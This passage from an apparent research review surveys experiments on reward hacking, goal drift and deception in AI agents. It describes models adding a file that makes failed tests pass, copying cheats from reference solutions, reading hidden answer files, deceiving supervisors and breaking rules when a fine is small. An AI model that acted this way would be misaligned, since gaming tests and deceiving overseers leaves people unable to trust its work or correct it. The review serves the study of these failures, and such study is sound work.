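Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested a longer range of counts. They trained an open model until it often cheated by adding a file that made failed tests appear to pass. They then showed 3, 5 or 10 of its passing submissions to other models as reference solutions, always from tasks other than the one to be solved. These are the shares of new submissions that cheated, for five of the 14 models:

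| Model | 3 references | 5 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The models did not follow a common curve. Two responded strongly to more references, two changed little, and GPT-5.5 almost never cheated. The reference count includes honest solutions as well as cheats, because the researchers didn't remove the honest ones from the pool. With references from a second source that showed a different way of cheating, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cheating rate rose from 21% to 28% and then fell to 15%.

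Using other tasks doesn't rule out copying, because the added file works on almost any task. A model could pass by reproducing the file word for word, so we would expect the same result whether it was imitating the examples or acting strategically.

A follow-up experiment gives a better hint of goal-sensitivity. When a model's first attempt failed, it received the test results and could try again for up to eight rounds, with the references still in context. With ten references, GPT-5.5 cheated at least once in 25% of these cases. At its first-attempt rate of 0.4%, it would have done so in only about 3% of cases over eight more tries. This suggests that it turned to the demonstrated cheat when honest work had failed.

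The comparison is limited because the retries involved only problems the model had failed, and the figure varied widely between runs. Feedback alone could also cause cheating, although in a related experiment with honest plans and repeated feedback, none of the 13 models tested (which did not include GPT-5.5) cheated on more than about 1% of problems.

### When the goal changes

Two studies of simulated trading come closer to the bottom row of the warehouse test, because the agent must eventually act against the pattern in its context. In the *Technical Report*, the profit phase lasted up to 64 steps before the switch back to emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made purchases that counted as drift, though it sometimes failed to sell what it already held.

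In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had failed to switch goals. The newer models drifted more when the first phase had lasted 32 steps than when it had lasted 16. After the longer phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognized that goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old holdings. That is hard to describe as copying purchases. The longer history may also have left them with more to sell, so the number of earlier steps isn't a clean measure of dose.

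None of this is deception, since the earlier steps followed a temporary goal or failed to pursue the current one. A short search found no experiment that varied the number of earlier deceptive turns, or of transcripts showing deception, while keeping the rest of the situation fixed. One may exist, but there is little direct evidence.

Some related studies fix the number of bad examples or only observe it. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models a history of three unsafe actions. The strongest aligned models chose another unsafe action less than 4% of the time, but 91 to 98% of the time when instructed to stay consistent with the history. *LH-Deception* (2025) reports more deception in longer interactions between an agent and a supervisor. Their length depended on how soon the supervisor accepted the work, so poor work could have caused both the extra rounds and the deception.

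*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found that models playing a series of word games almost always cheated again after cheating once. The first cheat may not have caused the next, because a model that had found the hidden answer file and was willing to use it would probably have used it again anyway.

### Incentives on their own

Other experiments change what a model stands to gain without adding examples. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, the rate of active deception was 50% at baseline, 56% with an offered reward and 68% under pressure. These are averages across models, but the reward lowered GLM-5.2's rate from 63% to 49%. Roth and colleagues found that raising the stakes of a game had little effect on cheating, though Claude and Gemini cheated less. Making the game harder, which makes an honest win less likely, usually increased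 cheating.

An experiment that includes only one level of incentive could miss the effect or get its direction wrong. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) asked models to choose suppliers under a rule that made the legal choice much more expensive. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a firmly worded rule every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, 34% of the time with a small and unlikely fine, and every time again with a large and likely one. The model apparently treated the small fine as a cost it could accept for breaking the rule.

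Okamoto and colleagues also crossed the size of the fine with news about other companies. When the prompt included news that a peer had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rate rose from 8% to 92% at the low level of enforcement. News that a peer had escaped an audit tended to lower compliance, significantly in two of the 12 models. Simple imitation of peers would not explain why the two kinds of news had opposite effects. But the reports described outcomes rather than demonstrating an act, and the experiment did not vary the number of peers in them.

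### From harmful requests to rates of deception

A curve from harmful-compliance experiments gives reason to suspect that a model that rarely deceives after a few bad examples might deceive more often after many, but it can't show how often. In the equation for the warehouse test, such experiments estimate a and the effect of g(n) for a different behavior, in situations where the model gains nothing by complying. They don't estimate c or d, which describe how the model responds when it can gain by deceiving.

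Borrowing the curve could lead to errors in either direction. Safety training directly targets harmful requests, so a model may resist them more strongly than it resists gaming a faulty test. But deceiving an overseer can require keeping track of what the overseer knows and telling a consistent story, which a model doesn't need to do when it writes a scam email on request. Results differ even among forms of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models most affected by the references of Hu and colleagues, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's main comparison. The models, the tasks or both could explain the difference.

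The relevant range of counts may differ too. Claude 2.0 needed more than 64 demonstrations before it answered half of the requests for deceptive content, while one accepted cheat took GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. The models and behaviors differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how much easier cheating is to spread. But an experimenter who saw that the many-shot curves are nearly flat below 16 examples, and so started a study of cheating at 16, could miss almost the whole effect.
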